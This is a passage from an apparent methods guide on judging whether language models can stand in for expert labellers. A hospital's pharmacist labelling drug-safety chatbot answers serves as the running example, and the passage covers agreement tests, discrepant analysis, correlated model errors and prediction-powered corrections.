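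Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated labellers whose true accuracy they controlled. With 100 items, the test passed 88 per cent of the models that were better than the people, and with 200 items it passed 98 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of the worse models passed at any sample size they tried. They therefore recommend about 100 items. However, those simulations had four possible labels, and they found that tasks with two labels require more items, so a hospital sorting answers into safe and unsafe should plan for more than 100.

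They also advise using the test only if the people's agreement with each other is at least 0.2. The margin grows as people disagree more, and in the simulations a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, which gave 201 combinations of model and dataset. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model passed in 71 of them, or 35 per cent. When they counted a pass with any of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95, or 47 per cent, partly because the models had several tries at the same items. With the best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, the model passed in 83.

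These rates combine small open-weight models with much stronger ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 12 of 20 datasets with the step-by-step prompt and on 16 with its choice of prompt. Results also varied widely by dataset. All 11 text models passed on one set of reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On that dataset, the alpha among people was 0.90, and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model raised the panel's agreement.

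One dataset, a collection of photographs, had correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed their test were also accurate. Of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that passing indicates accuracy on objective tasks where people are right 94 per cent of the time. On a task where people share a false belief, a model with the same belief would also pass, which Omar and colleagues list as a limitation of their test.

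*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, by He, Leng and colleagues (2025), describes an older, stricter procedure that tests whether a panel including the model is statistically equivalent to a panel of people. The procedure replaces all of one annotator's labels with the model's, does the same for each annotator in turn, and averages the agreement within the resulting panels. This average must be neither much lower nor much higher than the agreement among the people alone.

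| | Human labels required | A model fails if it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | The same three or more people on every item | Matches the others clearly less well than the person it replaces | Fixed, usually 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Equivalence test | The same people on every item | Lowers or raises the panel's agreement | Based on the gap in agreement between two groups of people |
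| AltRA-Test | At least three labels per item, from anyone | Lowers the panel's agreement | A tenth of the human disagreement |

A model more accurate than the pharmacists could fail the equivalence test because it would raise their agreement, so the test is a poor fit for drug safety. It suits research on how people differ, such as a survey of what readers find offensive. In such a survey, a model that always gave the most common opinion would hide the variation the researchers wanted to study. Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of AltRA-Test for this kind of research. They also suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups.

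### More answers or more experts

Suppose the hospital can pay for one more hour of a pharmacist's time, enough for 20 labels. If the first pharmacist labels 20 new answers, the interval around the model's agreement shrinks from about 7 points either way to about 6. If a second pharmacist labels 20 of the existing answers and matches the first on 18, the hospital can estimate that two pharmacists agree on between 70 and 97 per cent of answers. That estimate is crude, but the hospital had none before, so the first few extra hours are better spent on the second pharmacist.

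More pharmacists also help with claim (a) if the hospital wants to know how well the model agrees with pharmacists in general, not just with this one. Experts differ in how often they agree with a model, and having one expert label more answers doesn't average out that variation. The table assumes that the model's agreement with pharmacists averages 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points between pharmacists, and that each pharmacist labels different answers.

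| Pharmacists | Answers each | Total labels | Standard error of the average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Two pharmacists with 100 answers each give a better estimate than one pharmacist with 1,000. However, the standard deviation of 5 points is a guess, and the hospital could barely check it with only two pharmacists. The advantage would disappear if pharmacists were nearly interchangeable.

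Measuring agreement between pharmacists requires at least two labels per answer, and two are usually enough. With 200 labels in total and pharmacists who agree on 88 per cent of answers, the standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points whether two people label 100 answers, three label 67 or four label 50. A third label per answer is worth collecting if the hospital wants a majority vote or one of the tests above, both of which require it.

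Depth becomes the better option in Google Research's choice between breadth and depth when a project needs to know how divided experts are on each item. If 60 per cent of all pharmacists would call an answer unsafe, three of them will still all agree 28 per cent of the time, and the answer will look settled. Only many more labels on the same answer could reveal the split. The hospital needs this less because it must eventually label each answer safe or unsafe.

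With eight more hours of pharmacists' time, enough for 160 labels, the hospital might therefore have the second pharmacist label all 100 test answers and a third pharmacist label 60 of them. Every test answer would then have at least two labels, and the hospital could compare the model's labeling habits with those of three people instead of one.

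## Rechecking disagreements and using other models as labellers

If the hospital cannot find a second pharmacist, it may ask the first to recheck the answers on which the model disagreed, or have more language models label the same answers. Both methods tend to produce high agreement figures, but these figures are misleading.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Suppose the pharmacist rechecks the 14 disputed answers and now sides with the model on 7. The hospital changes those 7 labels and reports 93 per cent agreement instead of 86. Nobody rechecks the 86 answers on which the pharmacist and the model already agreed, so the figure can only rise or stay the same. Tossing a coin to decide each of the 14 would also give 93 per cent on average.

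Rechecking only the disagreements misses the agreements that the pharmacist would also change. If the pharmacist relabelled all 100 answers blind, the model should agree with the second round about as often as with the first, since the same person did both in the same way. On average, then, as many agreements should become disagreements as the reverse. With the self-agreement of 82 per cent assumed earlier, the pharmacist would change 18 labels, about nine towards the model and nine away from it. A recheck of the 14 disagreements would find only the nine changes towards the model and raise agreement from 86 to about 95 per cent, even though the model was no better.

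A pharmacist who takes more care the second time, or checks a reference database, may correct real mistakes. But even if all 14 new verdicts are right, the model's accuracy on this sample is at most 93 per cent. Each of the 86 agreements in which the model and the pharmacist are both wrong lowers that figure by a point, so five shared mistakes would reduce it to 88 per cent.

A careful recheck supports the conclusion that the model and the pharmacist were equally accurate on the sample, but it doesn't show how accurate they were. Each was right on seven of the disputed answers. They agreed on the other 86, so they were either both right or both wrong on each of those.

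### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and an imperfect established one on the same patients, apply a third test only where the first two disagree, and revise the results to match the third. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, criticised the use of this procedure to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia. The procedure makes the new test's sensitivity and specificity look too high even if the third test is perfect, and Hadgu concluded that researchers should not evaluate diagnostic tests this way.

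The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, also advises against it. Its statistical guidance includes a worked example with 220 patients whose true condition is known.

| New test | Compared with the established test | After rechecking the disagreements | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall match | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Share of positives detected | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

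The two tests agreed on 211 patients and were both wrong on seven of them, including six ill patients whom both missed. The recheck did not include those six, so a test that misses about one ill patient in seven appears to miss one in 46.

Discrepant analysis can make an estimate more accurate. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) points out that the original figures are often too low, so the higher revised figures may be closer to the truth. In the paper's invented example of 3,000 specimens, the new test has a true sensitivity of 95.6 per cent, but its sensitivity measured against the established test is 90 per cent. Rechecking all the disagreements and nothing else would give about 98.6 per cent, which is closer to the true figure. But a researcher who has checked only the disagreements cannot tell whether the revision helped.

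The practice has carried over to evaluations of AI. *Retrospective validation of MetaSystems' deep-learning-based digital microscopy platform* compared AI-assisted microscopy with manual microscopy for finding mycobacteria, the group that includes the cause of tuberculosis. After discrepant analysis, the two methods agreed on 273 of 286 slides, or 95.5 per cent. Bacterial cultures contradicted the shared result on 13 of those 273, so there were as many apparent mistakes among the agreements as there were remaining disagreements.

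*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) handled its disagreements better. A third test agreed with the new system on 55 of 86 disputed results and with the established one on 31. The researchers reported these counts separately and did not reclassify any results, because a third test run only on disputed samples could not establish which result was correct. The hospital could likewise report that the pharmacist sided with the model on 7 of 14 disputed cases and leave the 86 per cent unchanged.

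The hospital's recheck is also weaker than these medical ones, because the pharmacist is settling a disagreement that he or she is part of. The FDA guidance says that repeating either of the two original tests gives no useful information about performance. That is fair if the pharmacist only rereads the answer, but too strong if he or she looks things up.

### Seeing the model's reasoning

A pharmacist who receives a list of 14 disputed answers already knows that the model disagreed with the original label on each one. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a study by Agudo and colleagues in which people saw a system's assessment and then confirmed or changed it. The article reports that seeing the assessment first usually led people to agree blindly, even when the system was wrong.

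Those results concern the influence of the system's verdict, and a written explanation probably adds to it, since a capable model can make a plausible case for either label. If the hospital then uses the "corrected" labels as examples in the prompt, it will be presenting the model's own judgements as the expert's.

Still, an explanation may mention an interaction that the pharmacist forgot, so it should be shown eventually. The pharmacist can first relabel the answers without seeing the explanations and record the result, then read the explanations and record any further changes. If four labels change before the pharmacist reads the explanations and three more change afterward, the last three are the ones to check in an outside source.

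### A recheck that can lower the figure

Hawkins and colleagues recommend rechecking a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements. For the hospital, the procedure would be:

1. Take all 14 disagreements and a random half of the 86 agreements, and shuffle the 57 answers together.
2. Show the pharmacist only the answers, without the old labels, the model's labels or any explanations. Removing the names from the labels is not enough, because a pharmacist who sees two identical labels will know that the answer is an agreement.
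3. Count the changed labels in each group, and double the count for the agreements because only half of them were in the recheck.
4. Report agreement before and after, along with both counts.

Suppose the pharmacist changes 7 of the 14 disputed labels and 3 of the 43 undisputed labels that were also rechecked. Those 43 are half of the 86 undisputed labels, so the 3 changes stand for 6, and the revised agreement is 86 + 7 − 6 = 87 per cent. Rechecking only the disagreements would have given 93 per cent.

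The figure of 87 per cent is uncertain, because the pharmacist might change anywhere from 3 to 13 labels among all 86 agreements, which would put it between 80 and 90 per cent. Relabelling all 100 answers would remove that uncertainty but take five hours instead of just under three. The time saved by relabelling only some of the answers matters more in larger studies. In the example by Hawkins and colleagues, 800 checks split equally among the four cells of the table estimate the new test's sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 checks of randomly chosen specimens.

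A blind recheck, like any repeat round, cannot expose the pharmacist's false beliefs. According to the FDA guidance, an unbiased estimate requires a trusted reference standard to settle the disagreements and check at least some of the agreements. The hospital could look up 30 of the 74 answers that the pharmacist and the model both marked safe in an interaction database that neither had used. Even if all 30 were safe, up to about 10 per cent of such answers could be dangerous. Both would mark about 3,700 of the remaining 5,000 answers safe, so they could both miss as many as 350 dangerous ones.

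### Agreement between models

Labelling with other models is cheaper than any recheck, and measuring their agreement with each other requires no human labels. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, proposed using this agreement to judge whether a task suits models. They gave six models ten labelling tasks from five existing datasets and compared the models' labels with those of the original human raters. The table shows average Krippendorff's alpha for six of the tasks, using the three best models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

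| Task | Models with each other | Models with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Is a summary of some code accurate? | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Is the summary concise? | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Are two summaries similar? | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Does a sentence state a cause and effect? | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Does a code change fix a warning? | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

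Across the ten tasks, agreement between models had a rank correlation of 0.65 with agreement between models and people. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model can safely replace one human rating per item if the models' alpha with each other is above 0.5. Below that, they would use the model only for items where it is highly confident.

Low agreement between models is a useful warning. On the last task, two people agreed closely, but the models agreed neither with them nor with each other. A researcher could have found this weakness by comparing the models, without paying for any human labels. High agreement between models is much less informative, because where their alpha was around 0.7 or 0.8, their alpha with people ranged from 0.21 to 0.77. The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from ten tasks, four of which used the same code summaries.

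The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that 0.5 may be the wrong threshold elsewhere. Newer models may also reach it too easily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more mistakes in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

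Ahmed and colleagues also warn against replacing more than one person, because the models' agreement with each other would inflate overall agreement. Suppose the hospital adds three models to its first one, and the four agree with each other on 96 per cent of answers and with the pharmacist on 86 per cent. Six of the ten pairs of labellers now consist of two models, so average agreement rises from 86 to 92 per cent, although the original labels have not changed.

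### Seven raters and 90 astronomy questions

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (August 2026) is the astronomy study mentioned earlier, which found a kappa of 0.60 between two frontier models and 0.17 between two people. Its seven raters each judged 90 research questions generated from older papers. They used abstracts of later papers to decide whether astronomers had since answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or not addressed it.

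The panel consisted of two human raters and five models. One human rater was the study's author, who was not an expert and did not know which system had written each question or how the models had labelled it. The other was a commissioned team of professional annotators, which the study treats as the expert.

| Kappa with | Professional team | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | −0.03 |
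| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Non-expert | 0.17 | – |

Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71. The highest value, for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, is misleading because both models almost never chose "answered", which effectively left them fewer labels to disagree about. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60 and gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, even though they used all four labels.

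The non-expert was the outlier, choosing "not addressed" for only 9 questions, compared with the professional team's 24. The study suggests that he was less sceptical about what counts as progress on a question. The human kappa of 0.17 therefore does not show how well two experts would agree. A fairer comparison for the models' 0.60 is their kappa of 0.21 with the professional team, which is still much lower.

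The gap does not prove that the models were wrong, and the study attributes it mostly to its own label definitions. When the study replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions word for word, GPT-4.1's kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when the original prompt was rerun. The model had evidently relied on its associations with words like "answered" as well as on the definitions. Two models with similar associations could agree for that reason alone.

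### How many opinions a panel of models is worth

Researchers can express this overlap as an effective number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more models would barely help, because with that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

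*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

Shared errors make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models in the panel presumably account for some of that shortfall. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the vote missed a right answer that some model had given on about 14 per cent of them.

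Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues sorted political texts by how much the models disagreed, experts agreed with one another on 93 per cent of the texts where the models mostly agreed and on 60 per cent of those where the models did not. The hospital could therefore run several models on the 5,000 answers and send the pharmacist the ones they disagree on. This would find many of the hard answers but miss any on which every model makes the same mistake.

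### Latent-class models

A more ambitious approach is to use a latent-class model, which treats the true label as a hidden category and estimates each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Hui and Walter's method for two tests is one such model. With three or more labellers, the usual method is the one Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which can start from a majority vote. It estimates each labeller's error rates against that vote, re-estimates the probable true labels with more weight on labellers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

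Like Hui and Walter's method, the standard version assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, which is far from true of language models. Suppose the pharmacist and two language models are each right on 90 of 100 answers. The models share eight mistakes and each make two others, so they agree with each other on 96 answers. If their mistakes are unrelated to the pharmacist's, each model agrees with the pharmacist on 82.

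| | True accuracy | Estimate assuming independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 90% | 83% |
| Each model | 90% | 98% |

The estimates come from applying the earlier agreement formula to all three pairs. The calculation treats the models' shared mistakes as correct labels, so it counts the pharmacist's correct labels on those answers as errors. A hospital that relied on the result would overrule its pharmacist on answers the pharmacist had labelled correctly.

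Knowing the true error rates would not be enough to fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators, two of which share mistakes. Combining their votes using the correct error rates, but treating the votes as independent, produces the opposite label from a calculation that accounts for the shared mistakes.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that models' errors may depend on one another in any way, because the models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. If independence is not assumed, the labels give only a range for each quantity of interest. Different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well, so the FDA guidance recommends reporting results under a variety of assumptions.

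### Asking one model ten times

The same problem arises when researchers run one model repeatedly and treat each run as a separate labeller. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, with ten runs per item and three prompts. The models decided whether an answer to a reasoning problem matched the correct one, and human labels were available for checking.

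On the main set of 150 items, ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because a language model that misreads an item once will probably misread it again. The ordinary latent-class model cannot represent this, since it uses a binomial distribution for the number of "yes" answers, which assumes the runs are independent. If a language model wrongly said "yes" 20 per cent of the time, independently on each run, it would do so ten times in a row on about one item in ten million. The latent-class model therefore treats ten identical answers as overwhelming evidence that the language model is right, and pushes the language model's estimated error rates towards zero.

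Zhang and Martinez tested this in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. The binomial version's 95 per cent interval for this rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The binomial version also underestimated the sum of the model's two error rates every time, typically by 31 percentage points.

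Their alternative, the beta-binomial model, gives each item its own probability of a "yes". These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. One additional number, the correlation between runs, controls how widely they spread. If runs on the same item tend to give the same answer, the correlation is high and extra runs add little information. Estimating the correlation generally takes at least five runs per item.

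On the main set, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value in 90 per cent of cases, but they were about 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the binomial version. The binomial version had looked precise mainly because it counted the same opinion ten times.

The correction is also incomplete when runs are nearly identical. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten runs per item, the beta-binomial model estimated the sum of the two error rates at about 6 per cent on average, when the true sum was 25 per cent. The correlation showed no clear relation to model size, so the hospital can't assume that a bigger model would avoid the problem.

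Zhang and Martinez designed their method for repeated runs of one model. In a panel of different models, some pairs share far more mistakes than others, so a single correlation would not describe every pair. The hospital could measure how much its models' mistakes overlap if it had a random sample of answers with trustworthy labels, but it had hoped the extra models would replace such labels.

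## Using the model's labels while keeping the expert's as a correction

If the hospital only wants to know what share of the AI system's answers are unsafe, perhaps to decide whether to keep the system, it can use both the model and the pharmacist. It can have the model label all 5,000 remaining answers, then use the pharmacist's 100 labels to correct the total. This works even if the model failed every earlier test, because the hospital can estimate the model's errors from a random sample and adjust for them. A worse model mainly makes the corrected estimate less precise.

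If the model marks 1,000 of the 5,000 answers unsafe, the hospital should not report the unsafe rate as 20 per cent without correcting it. With a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 92.5 per cent, the model gives the right rate only when about 16 per cent of answers are unsafe. It would mark about 10 per cent unsafe if the true rate were 5 per cent, and about 34 per cent if the true rate were 50 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, in which an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. In the paper's simulations, the 95 per cent interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate.

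### Inverting the model's error rates

The first method estimates the true share of unsafe answers from the share the model marked unsafe. Epidemiologists have long used it to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models.

1. Measure the model's sensitivity and specificity on the pharmacist's 100 answers: 60 and 92.5 per cent.
2. Have the model label the 5,000 answers, and note the share it marks unsafe: 20 per cent.
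3. Calculate

rate = (model's positive rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the hospital, this is (0.20 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.925 − 1) = 0.125 / 0.525, or 23.8 per cent.

The model would mark 7.5 per cent of answers unsafe even if all of them were safe. Each percentage point of unsafe answers raises that figure by only 0.525 of a point, because the model flags 60 per cent of unsafe answers and 7.5 per cent of safe ones. The model marked 20 per cent of answers unsafe, which is 12.5 points above the starting level. That rise corresponds to 23.8 per cent of answers being unsafe (12.5 ÷ 0.525).

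Dividing by 0.525 also nearly doubles any error in the numbers above it. If the model's true specificity were 90.5 per cent instead of 92.5, the estimate would fall from 23.8 to 20.8 per cent. With *r* for the corrected rate and *p* for the model's positive rate, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/5,000 + (1 − *r*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/80 + *r*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/20] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

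The 80 and the 20 are the numbers of answers the pharmacist marked safe and unsafe. The 95 per cent interval for this method is about 13 points either way. The pharmacist's 100 labels alone give an estimate of 20 per cent unsafe, with an interval of 7.8 points either way, so the hospital would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

Lee and colleagues' criterion implies that when 20 per cent of answers are unsafe, a model with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 89 per cent on each for the method to beat the expert's labels alone. They tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

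They also suggest changing the mix of labelled items. By their formula, the hospital would want about 37 unsafe answers and 63 safe ones, which would narrow the interval to about 12 points. However, the hospital cannot know which answers the pharmacist will call unsafe until they have been labelled.

### Adding the average difference

The second method subtracts the model's rate from the pharmacist's on the 100 shared answers and adds the difference to the model's rate on the 5,000. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a family of methods for combining a few trusted labels with many model predictions.

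1. Note the share of the 5,000 answers that the model marks unsafe: 20 per cent.
2. On the 100 shared answers, subtract the model's rate from the pharmacist's: 20 − 18 = 2 points.
3. Add the two numbers: 22 per cent.

To calculate the interval, score each shared answer +1 if only the pharmacist marked it unsafe, −1 if only the model did, and 0 if they agreed. The hospital has eight answers at +1, six at −1 and 86 at 0, which gives a variance of 0.1396. The 95 per cent interval then extends

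1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/5,000 + 0.1396/100) = 0.074,

or about 7.4 points, either way. Almost all of this comes from the 100 shared answers, so having the model label another 50,000 would barely help.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a refinement that gives the model's labels a weight, λ, between the full weight of the plain method and none at all. The estimate becomes

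pharmacist's rate on the 100 + λ × (model's rate on the 5,000 − model's rate on the 100).

The best λ for the hospital is about 0.56, so the estimate is 20 + 0.56 × 2 = 21.1 per cent, with an interval of 6.6 points either way.

With two labels, the weighted version can be worked out from the share of answers under each model label that the pharmacist called unsafe. Of the 100 answers the pharmacist labelled, the model flagged 18 as unsafe and passed 82. The pharmacist called 12 of the 18 unsafe, and 8 of the 82. Applying those shares to the 1,000 answers the model flagged and the 4,000 it passed gives about 667 + 390 = 1,057 unsafe answers, which is again 21.1 per cent.

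| | Estimated share unsafe | 95% interval | Pharmacist's labels needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's 100 labels alone | 20% | ±7.8 points | 100 |
| First method: inverting the error rates | 23.8% | ±13.0 points | 36 |
| Second method: adding the difference | 22% | ±7.4 points | 112 |
| Second method, weighted | 21.1% | ±6.6 points | 141 |

The uncorrected rate would have an interval of only about 1.1 points either way, but it would measure how often the model applies the label "unsafe", which is not what the hospital wants to know.

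### Why the two estimates differ

The model marked 18 per cent of the sample unsafe but 20 per cent of the 5,000 answers. If it had marked 18 per cent of both, each method would have returned the pharmacist's figure of 20 per cent. The first method multiplies the two-point difference by 1.9 before adding it to the pharmacist's figure, because it assumes that the model's unsafe rate rises by only about half as much as the true rate. The second method adds the two points unchanged, and its weighted version adds about one point.

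In a random sample of 100, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The second method is then the better choice, because it is more precise and requires only a random sample, whatever kinds of error the model makes.

The first method has an advantage when the sample and the remaining answers come from different periods. Suppose the AI system gets worse, so that 40 per cent of its new answers are unsafe, but the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model then marks 28.5 per cent of them unsafe. Using the old sample, the first method recovers the correct 40 per cent, while the second gives 30.5 per cent and its weighted version about 26 per cent. Lee and colleagues recommend the first method largely for this reason.

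But the model's error rates may change too. If many of the new unsafe answers concern herbal remedies that the model has little information about, its sensitivity might fall to 40 per cent. It would then mark 20.5 per cent of answers unsafe, and the first method would estimate 25 per cent instead of the true 40 per cent. Detecting this change requires fresh labels from the pharmacist.

### How much expert time the model saves

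With the weighted method, the pharmacist's 100 labels are equivalent to about 141, which saves about two hours at three minutes a label. As agreement between the model and the pharmacist rises, the saving grows slowly at first and then quickly. The table shows this for 100 pharmacist labels among 5,100 answers. It uses Arawjo's rearrangement of the earlier sample-size formula, where ρ² is the squared correlation between the model's labels and the pharmacist's. The agreement column assumes that the pharmacist and the model each mark 20 per cent of answers unsafe.

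| Agreement | ρ² | 100 labels are worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.2 | 124 | ±7.0 points |
| 86% | 0.3 | 142 | ±6.6 points |
| 88% | 0.4 | 165 | ±6.1 points |
| 93% | 0.6 | 243 | ±5.0 points |
| 97% | 0.8 | 464 | ±3.6 points |

In Arawjo's simulations of statistical tests, the gains were similar but slightly smaller, averaging 1.57 times at a ρ² of 0.4. At a ρ² of 0.2, the gain in the least favourable conditions was only 1.06 times, which would hardly justify the effort of setting up the model. The R package *pppower*, presented in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), calculates how many expert labels a study needs for a particular test.

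Even when agreement is high, using the model's labels may save little expert labelling. In the earlier case where only 5 per cent of answers were unsafe, agreement was 91 per cent, but 100 expert labels combined with the model's would be only as informative as 116 expert labels alone. In that case, the model's false alarms would outnumber the unsafe answers it caught.

Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for yes-or-no judgments. If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it is judging, no unbiased correction based on random samples can make the expert's labels worth more than twice as many labels used alone. In their experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit depends on the gap between the judge and the system it judges, and both are now far better.

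With very few expert labels, the weighted method can do worse than the expert's labels alone, because the hospital has to estimate λ from the same sample. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum correlation at which the method helps. For normally distributed scores, this minimum is 1/√(*n* − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 labels and 0.28 with 15. The hospital's correlation is 0.55, so the weighted method should do better than the expert's labels alone in either case.

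### Comparing two AI systems

Suppose the hospital is considering replacing its AI system and wants to know whether the current system or a new one gives fewer unsafe answers. The hospital already knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, so it may be tempted to apply the first method to both systems without asking the pharmacist for more labels.

Correcting the model's labels with error rates measured on an old system can make a new system look much safer than it is. Suppose 20 per cent of each system's answers are unsafe, but the new system writes more persuasively, so the model catches only 40 per cent of its unsafe answers. The model will mark 14 per cent of the new system's answers unsafe, and correcting that figure with the old error rates will give an estimate of 12 per cent, well below the true 20 per cent.

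Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With one shared set of error rates, the first method estimated that Gemma was 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to be useful. The second method, with separate labels for each model, estimated that Gemma was 15 points ahead, with an interval of 6 to 24 points ahead. The direction was right, but the estimate was too high and the interval excluded the true value.

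The warning sign was the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which the first method divides by. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and random guessing would give 0. The hospital's 0.525 is much better, though with 20 unsafe answers its interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.75. Fiedler recommends reporting this value for each system, with its interval, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems. Shared error rates can still mislead when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the values for the two models did not clearly differ and the models were almost equally accurate, but using shared error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind.

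The hospital should therefore have the pharmacist label a random sample from each system and use those labels to correct the comparison, even if the model seems to agree closely with the pharmacist. Arawjo shows why with constructed data on two versions of a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. One version wrote better but shorter feedback, and the model judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The judge agreed closely with human ratings (intraclass correlation 0.83), but its raw scores showed no difference between the versions. A correction based on 15 human ratings per version put the version with shorter feedback 1.4 points ahead on a 25-point scale, close to the 1.5-point difference Arawjo had built into the data.

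### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Sometimes the hospital needs a decision more than an estimate. For example, it might keep the AI system only if it can show that fewer than 30 per cent of answers are unsafe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the first method into a test for such decisions.

1. Calculate the share of answers that the model would mark unsafe if exactly 30 per cent were: 0.075 + 0.525 × 0.30, or 23.3 per cent.
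2. Subtract an allowance for chance, including the uncertainty in the model's error rates. For a 5 per cent risk of wrongly approving the system, it is about 6.5 points.
3. Approve the system if the model marks fewer than the remaining 16.8 per cent unsafe.

The model marks 20 per cent of the answers unsafe, so the AI system fails. But it would pass on the pharmacist's labels alone, because if 30 per cent of a system's answers were unsafe, a sample of 100 would contain 20 or fewer unsafe answers less than 2 per cent of the time.

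The test is weak because the hospital knows the model's error rates only roughly. If it knew them exactly, the allowance would shrink to about one point and the system would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they tried. They acknowledge that prediction-powered methods are often more sensitive than theirs, but prefer a test that shows how the judge errs.

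Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the gap by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together from all the labels. Their method keeps each error rate within a range that the human-labelled sample makes plausible, which adds a little bias but makes the estimates more stable. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, and by up to about 30 per cent in a version that treats items differently according to the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. For the hospital, the limits on the error rates would make no difference, and the method would give the same 21.1 per cent as the weighted correction.

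### Mistakes that the correction keeps

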